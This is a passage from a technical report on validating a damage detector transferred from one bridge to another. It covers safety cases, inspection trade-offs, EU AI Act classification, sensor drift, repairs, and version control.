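| Guided, any remaining transaction (two methods) | 65% and 63% |

Monitoring a bridge is closest to the second row, because an inspector can't go back to an earlier day. Wu and colleagues suspect the cause is the rarity of fraud, made worse by the initial model's confident mistakes. The model gave 39 of the 223 frauds a probability below 1%, so the guided methods seldom chose them. A run that includes none of them underestimates both the fraud rate and its own uncertainty. This happened even though each method mixed guided and random selection equally.

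Reweighting can't help at all with the cost-based inspection rule, which gives confident misses no chance of selection for a weight to correct.

### A validation plan for one bridge

Suppose an owner wants to install a transferred detector on a three-span concrete road bridge that has shown no damage. The source is a similar bridge that researchers damaged before its demolition. The owner will inspect the bridge once for each spell of alarms. The invented figures used earlier still apply, so an inspection costs €5,000, damage that nobody finds in time costs €5 million, and damage begins once in 1,000 years.

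1. Write down the kinds and sizes of damage that the detector must catch, the deadline for catching them, and what counts as a successful transfer.
2. Use the first year of healthy data to align the target with the source. Then freeze the features, the mapping and the alarm threshold.
3. Run the frozen detector for a second year on this bridge, and do the same on nine similar bridges, each with its own alignment. Inspect all ten at the end to confirm that they are sound, and count the spells of false alarms.
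4. Place concrete blocks at eight positions on the bridge, one at a time, and compare each drop in frequency with the drop that a finite-element model predicts.
5. Use that model, which must not be the one that trained the detector, to simulate 59 cases of damage. Draw the kind, place and size at random from the list in step 1, and add each case to healthy recordings from a randomly chosen week.
6. Collect records from similar bridges that had real, confirmed damage. Apply the method to each in turn with its labels hidden, and score the result.
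7. Put a novelty detector through steps 3 to 6 at the same false-alarm rate.

Suppose that the owner finds five bridges for step 6 and that the detector passes every test. Each limit below has 95% confidence.

| Evidence | Result | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Second year, this bridge alone | No false alarms | 3 spells a year |
| Second year, all ten bridges | No false alarms | 0.3 spells a year per bridge |
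| Concrete blocks | 8 of 8 drops match the model | 31% of positions don't match |
| Simulated damage | 59 of 59 caught | 5% of simulated damage missed |
| Bridges with real damage | 5 of 5 transfers succeed | 45% of similar bridges fail |

The limit of 0.3 spells a year assumes that the ten bridges raise false alarms independently. If one cold snap could set off most of them together, the evidence is closer to one bridge-year than ten, and the limit is closer to 3 spells a year.

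The owner can't combine these limits into one missed-detection rate, because some describe simulated damage and others describe different bridges. The owner can still work out a pessimistic cost. Assume that the detector catches all damage in time on bridges where the transfer works and none where it fails. With 45% failures and 0.3 false alarms a year, the expected cost is

0.45 × €5,000 + 0.3 × €5,000 = €3,750 a year

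before paying for the sensors. Inspecting every five years costs €4,000 and doing nothing costs €5,000. With only two damaged bridges in step 6, the limit on failures rises to 78% and the cost to about €5,400, so the plan could no longer show that the detector beats doing nothing. Z24 and S101 are the only two similar bridges with real damage that the published transfers between real bridges have used.

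With five test bridges, the owner can claim that the detector should cause fewer than one needless inspection every three years, if the weather is like the test year's. The owner can also claim that it catches at least 95% of the listed damage as the model simulates it, and that the method works on at least 55% of bridges like those five. The owner can't yet claim any detection rate for real damage on this bridge.

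## Making the safety case and keeping it valid in service

The validation plan gives the owner separate limits on false alarms, missed simulated damage and failed transfers to similar bridges, but the owner still has to decide how far to rely on the detector. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In Britain, operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms write one for their regulators. The stated use matters because a detector that is safe as an extra check on a bridge can be unsafe as the only check.

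### A safety case for one bridge

If the detector passed every test in the validation plan for the three-span road bridge, the evidence would support a modest claim that the bridge is at least as safe with the detector as without it, provided the five-yearly inspections continue. Under the same condition, it would also support the claim that the owner will more often than not learn of the listed kinds of damage in time. A stronger claim than "more often than not" isn't justified, because five successful transfers out of five show only that the method works on at least 55% of similar bridges.

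The claim holds only within operating limits, which are the conditions that the evidence covers.

| Operating limit | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge is as it was in the calibration year | Inspection after the second year, log of works | Unrecorded repairs or resurfacing |
| The weather is within the range of the healthy record | Two years of temperature readings | A harder frost |
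| All the sensors work | Daily comparison of neighbouring sensors | Slow drift in one sensor |
| The damage is of a listed kind and size | 59 simulated cases, 8 positions of concrete blocks | The model may misrepresent cracks |
| Damage changes the features as it did on the source | 5 successful transfers out of 5 | Up to 45% of similar bridges could fail |
| An inspector comes within a week of an alarm | Trial alarms | Staff may start to ignore alarms |

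The transfer, in the fifth row, is the weakest part of the safety case. Suppose the chance of failure is 2% for the sensors, 5% for the weather, 45% for the transfer and 1% for the inspector's response. The chance that at least one of them fails is then at most the sum, 53%. Eliminating the other three risks would reduce this only to 45%, whereas twelve successful transfers out of twelve would cut the transfer's figure to 22% and the total to 30%. The sum is pessimistic because the 45% is an upper limit and not a measured rate, but the owner should still spend the next euro on finding more damaged bridges to test.

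The safety case must also state which damage the detector can't find. The ruptured tendons on Z24 barely changed two of its natural frequencies, so the case for a detector that relies on frequencies should exclude tendon damage, and the owner should record who looks for it instead. An outside reviewer should then look for flaws in the argument, for example by asking whether the team left out any failed transfers.

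### Adding to inspections or replacing them

Suppose again that damage begins once in 1,000 years and causes a €5 million loss two years later, and that inspections always find any damage present. Inspecting every five years then finds 40% of damage before it causes the loss. The table shows how much damage is not found in time if the owner adds a detector to those inspections or replaces them with one.

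| Share of damage the detector catches | Unfound, detector added | Unfound, detector instead |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6% | 10% |
| 40% | 36% | 60% |
| 0% | 60% | 100% |

If a detector finds no damage, adding it to inspections leaves the bridge as safe as before, and the owner loses only the money spent on sensors and false alarms. But if it replaces inspections, the share of damage that goes unfound rises from 60% to 100%.

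An owner who considers only cost could drop inspections too early. Inspecting every five years costs €4,000 a year, including the expected loss. Leaving out the cost of sensors and false alarms, a detector without inspections costs less than that once it catches more than 20% of damage. But it has to catch 40% to be as safe as the inspections. Between 20% and 40%, the owner saves money but more damage goes undetected.

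The evidence needed also depends on how fast damage develops, because inspectors have more time to find slow damage. The next table shows how many independent cases of real damage the detector must catch, without a miss, to show with 95% confidence that the bridge is as safe as it was with five-yearly inspections.

| Time from onset to failure | Found by five-yearly inspections | Cases needed to stretch inspections to ten years | Cases needed to stop inspections |
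|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 40% | 3 | 4 |
| 4 years | 80% | 8 | 14 |
| 4.5 years | 90% | 15 | 29 |
| 5 years | 100% | no number is enough | no number is enough |

Inspections are a weak safeguard against damage that ruins a bridge in two years, so it takes little evidence to show that a detector matches them. It takes more for slow damage such as corrosion, because inspections are a strong safeguard there. Inspectors sometimes miss damage, which somewhat lowers the standard the detector has to meet, but the owner then needs to know how often they miss it.

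Each kind of damage needs its own row and its own cases. With three kinds that each take four years to cause failure, the detector must find all of 42 cases before inspections can stop. An average over all three kinds would hide the failure of a detector that finds every settled pier but no corroded girder. Inspectors also notice problems that no vibration classifier detects, such as blocked drains and loose parapets.

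Stopping inspections also removes the main way of finding out that the detector is wrong. While inspections continue, an inspector will eventually find a crack in a structure that the detector classified as healthy with high confidence. Without inspections, the first sign of the error may be a structural failure. An owner who wants fewer inspections should therefore lengthen the interval between them in steps and keep some visits that don't depend on the detector.

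A detector added to regular inspections can still do some harm if inspectors look less carefully at a bridge it classifies as healthy. If that made them miss 10% of the damage they would otherwise find, five-yearly inspections would find 36% of damage in time instead of 40%, and the detector would have to catch about 6% of damage to make up for it. Inspectors can avoid the problem by finishing their report before they see the detector's output.

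### Published guidance

The University of York published AMLAS, a method for building the safety case of a machine-learning component, in 2021. It has six stages: define the component's role, set its safety requirements, manage the data, train the model, verify it and deploy it. Each stage produces part of the safety argument and the evidence for it. AMLAS has no stage for transferring a model between assets, but its first stage describes the component's operating environment. A new bridge is a new environment, so an engineer who follows the method has to repeat the later stages. The data stage is the hardest to satisfy because it requires data that cover the intended use, and the target bridge has no damage data.

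Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a system, such as an automatic shutdown, working correctly. The international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) discusses three arrangements: AI inside a safety function, a conventional safety function that guards equipment run by AI, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The report is informative and sets no requirements, and it has no procedure for moving a model between assets. Guarding AI-run equipment with a conventional safety function is similar to keeping the inspections, because the safeguard works whatever the AI does.

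Aviation has guidance specific to SHM. SAE International's *Guidelines for Implementation of Structural Health Monitoring on Fixed Wing Aircraft* (2021) defines SHM as acquiring and analysing data from on-board sensors to characterise a structure's health, which covers a transferred classifier. The 2013 edition had chapters on system requirements, validation and verification, and certification, but none on moving a trained model from one aircraft to another. *New Guidelines for Implementation of Structural Health Monitoring in Aerospace Applications* says that manufacturers, operators, regulators and researchers developed the first edition, and that the industry had been slow to adopt SHM.

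SAE International's companion report *Structural Health Monitoring Considerations and Guidance Specific to Rotorcraft* (2020) extends the guidelines to helicopters. In August 2026, SAE cancelled another companion report, *Perspectives on Integrating Structural Health Monitoring Systems into Fixed-Wing Military Aircraft*, which described the views of two military organisations and set no rules.

Italy's infrastructure ministry issued guidelines in 2020 that sort existing bridges into five classes of attention, which determine how closely owners inspect and monitor them. The guidelines contain no procedure for validating a classifier trained on another bridge. Zhang and Liang list certifiable adaptation systems as a direction for future research, and observe that studies often neglect the uncertainty that engineering decisions depend on. For now, an owner has to build the safety case for a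 transferred detector from general methods.

### Which monitors the EU AI Act treats as high-risk

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including safety components in the management of road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. An AI system is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that is covered by a law listed in Annex I and needs outside approval.

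Whether a damage detector on a road bridge counts as high-risk AI depends mainly on whether it is a safety component. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include systems that detect a need for maintenance or inspection, as a damage detector does, if skipping that work could directly endanger the structure and people. But the draft also gives an example of a road system that falls outside the category, a predictive-maintenance tool that is one precaution among several and "not essential for the safe operation of the system". Under the draft, assessors should consider whether a backup could prevent the harm.

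Read together, these passages classify a detector as high-risk if it replaces inspections, but not if it supplements a full inspection schedule. The same software could therefore become high-risk when the owner cancels the inspections.

The draft's examples for other infrastructure are harder to reconcile. In one, a system that detects anomalies in an electricity grid to support decisions on critical functions such as shutdowns is high-risk. In another, a system that warns the control centre of a coming outage is not, because the operator decides what to do and the warning is only one safeguard. A patrolling robot in a heating plant is also excluded because it can only detect problems, although detection counts as a safety function elsewhere in the draft. An owner whose detector only sends warnings could therefore cite these examples to argue either that it is high-risk or that it is not.

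The draft adds the condition that a system falls under the infrastructure heading only if its user is an organisation that a member state has designated as critical under the 2022 directive on the resilience of critical entities. This excludes many owners. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) points out that the same system is outside the scope if another owner uses it. Designated owners don't have to tell suppliers their status and can instead require compliance in the contract.

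*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the definition in July 2026, after the Commission issued the draft. A component now has a safety function if the provider intends it to protect people or property by preventing or reducing health and safety risks. The definition excludes systems used solely for convenience, efficiency or non-safety quality control, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

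Under the amendment, a detector that replaces inspections is high-risk, because its failure would endanger people if nothing backs it up. The status of a detector that supplements inspections is less clear. If the supplier markets it as a way to prevent collapses, its purpose fits the amendment's wording even when inspections continue, despite the example in the draft guidelines. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission intends to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026. Until then, an owner who treats a supplementary detector as outside the high-risk category should write down the reasons.

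| Monitor | High-risk? | From |
|---|---|---|
| Road bridge, beside full inspections | Probably not, on the draft guidelines | – |
| Road bridge, instead of inspections, designated owner | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Road bridge, owner not designated | Not under the infrastructure heading | – |
| Gas pipeline, independent safety systems in place | No, on the draft guidelines | – |
| Railway, aircraft or machine | Only as a safety component of a product that needs outside approval | 2 August 2028, with duties mostly set by sector law |

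The Act applies to high-risk systems already in service on the starting date only if their design later changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities, which own many road bridges, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

The draft defines road traffic as surface roads and excludes waterways, so that heading covers neither the miter gates of a navigation lock nor a railway bridge such as Vänersborg, although rail law may cover the bridge's monitor. The July amendment moved machinery into the group of products for which sector law sets most of the duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) requires the Commission to add requirements for AI safety components to the machinery rules, and requires new aviation rules on such components to take the AI Act's requirements into account.

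An owner who uses a supplementary detector to replace inspections may also take on the supplier's legal duties, because under Article 25 of the Act, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider. The July amendment requires the original supplier to help by disclosing known limitations and failure modes and by giving access for testing, unless that supplier had clearly ruled out high-risk use. For a transferred detector, the most valuable information to request is which transfers failed.

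Under Article 10 of the AI Act, training and test data must reflect the setting in which a high-risk system will work, as far as its purpose requires. This is the Act's closest provision to the transfer problem, but it doesn't specify how much damage data from another bridge is enough. Technical standards could fill that gap, and a system that meets the official ones is presumed to comply. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) lists only one such standard for high-risk systems so far, on quality management.

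### Weather outside the record

Calibrating a detector over one mild winter does not show how it will perform in a severe one. When the temperature leaves the range of the healthy record, the software should report "not validated" instead of "healthy" or "damaged". On the Z24 bridge, a straight line fitted to warm-weather data would not have predicted the effect of frost.

The range has to cover more than the current air temperature. Concrete warms and cools slowly, so a bridge at 5°C after a week of frost is in a different state from one at 5°C after a mild week. A simple precaution is to record the average temperature of the past few days as well as the current one, and to require both to be inside the range.

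The deadline for finding damage determines how long the owner can tolerate the gap. If the deadline is two weeks and a cold spell lasts ten days, the detector still has four days to find damage that began on the first day of the spell. If the spell lasts a month, the owner needs an inspection or a traffic restriction to cover the gap. Once an inspector confirms after the thaw that the bridge is sound, the engineer can add the cold readings to the healthy record.

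### Sensors that drift or fail

Zhang and Liang name sensor malfunction, drift and missing data among the difficulties of long-term monitoring. Drift matters most when it hides damage. At Useldange, one degree of warming lowers the first natural frequency by about 0.03 Hz. If the thermometer there drifts to read 2°C too warm, the software will predict a frequency about 0.06 Hz too low, which hides about two-thirds of a 2% (0.09 Hz) drop caused by damage. A thermometer that reads 2°C too cold causes false alarms instead, which somebody will investigate.

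An accelerometer that loses sensitivity hardly affects the measured natural frequencies, but it distorts the mode shapes. If the midspan sensor on a simple span reads 20% low, the first mode shape changes from 0.7, 1, 0.7 to 0.7, 0.8, 0.7. The modal assurance criterion (MAC) between these shapes is still 0.99, so a MAC check would pass. A detector that uses mode shapes to locate damage could still mistake the dip for a local change in the bridge. Comparing each sensor's amplitude with its neighbours' every day is a more sensitive check.

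When a sensor needs replacing, the engineer should run the old and new ones side by side if the old one still works. Suppose the engineer wants to know any offset in the measured frequency to within 0.005 Hz. Readings taken at the same moment share the same weather, so the difference between the two sensors might have a standard deviation of only 0.01 Hz, and 16 pairs are enough. Comparing readings from before and after the swap, which usually have a standard deviation of 0.05 Hz at this bridge, would take about 770 independent readings from each period.

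### Repairs

A repair can make a detector miss damage without any outward sign. The target bridge has a healthy mean frequency of 5.00 Hz, a standard deviation of 0.05 Hz and an alarm limit of 4.875 Hz, so a crack that lowers the frequency by 0.15 Hz triggers the alarm on 69% of readings. Suppose strengthening the deck raises the healthy mean to 5.10 Hz and nobody realigns the detector. The same crack now lowers the frequency to 4.95 Hz and triggers the alarm on only 7% of readings. The false-alarm rate also falls almost to zero, so the detector seems to have improved.

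Changes that lower the frequency are easier to notice. If new asphalt adds mass and the healthy mean falls to 4.90 Hz, about 31% of healthy readings set off the alarm.

Poole and colleagues aligned readings taken before and after the repair of the KW51 railway bridge, and after alignment none fell into the damage group. But the bridge was never damaged, so the result can't show whether a detector trained before the repair would have caught damage after it.

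In another study of repair, listed by Zhang and Liang, Yano and colleagues (2023) applied joint distribution adaptation to vibration features from European railway bridges before and after a retrofit. That method works best with data from several conditions of the repaired bridge, but just after a repair there is normally data from only one. Normal condition alignment (NCA) works better then because it needs only healthy readings.

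After a repair, a bridge's own earlier data are a better source than data from any other bridge, because its spans, supports and sensors stay the same. But aligning the healthy readings from before and after the repair does not correct for changes in how the readings respond to damage. In the earlier example of two masses joined to each other and to two walls by three equal springs, a repair that doubles the stiffness of the middle spring raises the second natural frequency by 29%. A 10% stiffness loss in the left spring then lowers that frequency by 0.5% instead of 0.8%, while the same loss in the middle spring lowers it by about 4% instead of about 3%. The engineer can calculate such changes with a model of the repaired structure but cannot find them from healthy readings.

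The calculated shift also includes the difference in weather if the readings before the repair come from spring and those after it come from autumn. On the openLAB research bridge, temperature alone moved the frequencies by 1–2% within two weeks, about as much as the strengthening in the example. Comparing readings taken at matching temperatures reduces this error. After an autumn repair, the bridge has no healthy winter record in its new state, so the detector should report "not validated" in frost until that record exists.

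Automatic realignment can hide damage. Suppose the software recalculates the healthy mean every day from the past 90 days, and a crack lowers the frequency by 0.15 Hz over three years. The moving mean trails the frequency by about 45 days, so the gap between them is only 0.15 × 45/1,095 = 0.006 Hz, or 0.12 standard deviations, which is too small to trigger the alarm. With a fixed mean, the gap would reach three standard deviations. An engineer should therefore realign only after a known event, and only after an inspector has found the bridge sound.

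### When to suspend, realign or revalidate

The owner should agree on the triggers before installation, because it is tempting to explain away a bad month once the detector is running. The safety case can include a table like this one:

| Trigger | Immediate response | Before the detector returns |
|---|---|---|
| Weather outside the healthy record | Report "not validated" | Weather back in range, or an inspection and a longer record |
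| Sensor fault or replacement | Stop using features from that sensor | Side-by-side readings agree |
| Repair, resurfacing or new bearings | Suspend | Inspection, realignment, new block test and new simulated damage |
| Monthly mean moves by more than 0.075 Hz | Inspect | Known cause, then realignment if the bridge is sound |
| Two spells of false alarms in a year | Review the threshold | New threshold, tested on fresh healthy data |
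| Flood, earthquake or vehicle strike | Inspect, whatever the detector reports | Bridge confirmed sound, or a repair followed by the steps above |
| Damage that the detector missed | Suspend, and restore any inspections that were cut | Full revalidation, with the miss included |

The numbers come from the running example. If unusual weather lasts a week, a month of daily readings is worth about four independent ones, so the monthly mean has a typical error of 0.05/√4 = 0.025 Hz, and three times that is 0.075 Hz. The check has to cover both rises and falls in frequency because a rise can't come from lost stiffness, but it can come from an unreported repair that now hides damage. At the validated limit of 0.3 spells of false alarms a year, two or more in one year would happen by chance only about 4% of the time. A single spell would happen in about a quarter of years, so it doesn't justify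 suspending the detector.

If the detector misses a crack, the bridge becomes the sixth test of the method and its first failure. With five successes and one failure, the upper limit on the share of similar bridges where the method fails rises from 45% to 58%. The pessimistic cost rises from €3,750 to about €4,400 a year, which is more than the €4,000 for inspecting every five years. Owners of other bridges in the same programme should also hear about the miss, because the same limit applies to their bridges.

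### Version changes

A detector can change without anyone deciding to change it, for example when a supplier updates a signal-processing library or when an inspector's label shifts the mapping. These rules keep the evidence attached to the software that is actually running:

1. Give one version number to the whole chain, from sensor settings to alarm threshold, and store it with every reading.
2. Collect inspection labels and apply them together as a new version, perhaps once a year, instead of letting each label alter the live detector.
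3. Run the new version beside the old one on the same readings, and have an engineer explain every disagreement. On a sound bridge this compares false alarms only.
4. Repeat the simulated-damage test for any change to the features, mapping, classifier or threshold. A change to the alarm message needs only a trial alarm.
5. Record every version tested, including the ones that failed.
6. Install the new version on one bridge before the rest, and keep the old one ready to restore. An error in shared software could otherwise disable every detector in the population at once.

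The fifth rule guards against a team testing new versions of a detector until one passes by chance. A detector that misses 5% of simulated damage has a 4.8% chance of catching 59 cases out of 59. If a team tests ten such versions independently, the chance that at least one passes is 39%. Requiring each version to catch 104 cases out of 104 keeps that chance below 5%.

Version rules also have legal weight for a high-risk detector. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, a substantial modification requires a new assessment, but for systems that continue to learn in service, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as one. A supplier can therefore carry out the yearly update and the realignment after repairs as planned if the original file describes them, but may otherwise need a new assessment each time. For detectors already in service on the starting date,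 the Act's application depends on whether the design changes significantly, and the amended article does not specify whether a realignment is enough.
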